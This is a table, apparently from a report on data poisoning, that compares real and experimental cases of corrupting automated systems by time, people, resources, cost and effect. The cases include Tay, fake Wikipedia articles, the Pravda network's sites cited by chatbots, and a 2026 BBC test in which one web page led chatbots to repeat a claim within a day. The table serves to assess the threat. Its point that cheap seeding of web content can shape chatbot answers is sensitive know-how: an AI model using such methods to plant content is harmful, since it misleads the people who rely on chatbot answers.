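| Network detector, 2009 (experiment) | Three weeks of chaff | Research team | Control of a network entry point | Unknown | Missed floods rose from 3.67% to 50% in simulation; duration unknown |
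| Zhemao, 2010–2022 (not aimed at AI) | Over ten years of writing | One | At least four Wikipedia accounts | Unknown | 206 false articles, some online for years; effect on AI unknown |
| Doctored antivirus files at Microsoft, 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | Altered copies of clean programs | Unknown | Three legitimate programs blocked; fixed within eight hours |
| Turkish trends, from 2015 | Unknown | Unknown | Hijacked accounts, deleted tweets | Unknown | Almost half of top-five keywords in summer 2019; attacks continued in 2021 |
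| Tay, 2016 | About six hours | Unknown | Twitter accounts, one command | Unknown | Offensive posts until shutdown about seven hours later; learning unproved |
| Fake YouTube visits, 2017 (test) | One week of study, three of visits | Two researchers | One server, changing internet addresses | About $10 a month for addresses | Each video on over 200 lists on average; duration unknown |
| Gmail "not spam" reports, 2017–2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Gmail accounts | Unknown | Unknown |
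| Pravda network's Western sites, from 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Copying and translation software | Unknown | Some chatbots cite the sites; effect on training unknown |
| Romanian election, 2024 | About two weeks of intense activity | Unknown | Fake accounts, paid influencers | $381,000 to TikTok users; the rest unknown | Effect on feed and vote unknown |
| BBC hot-dog test, 2026 | 20 minutes | One | One web page | Unknown | Chatbots repeated the claim within a day; duration unknown |
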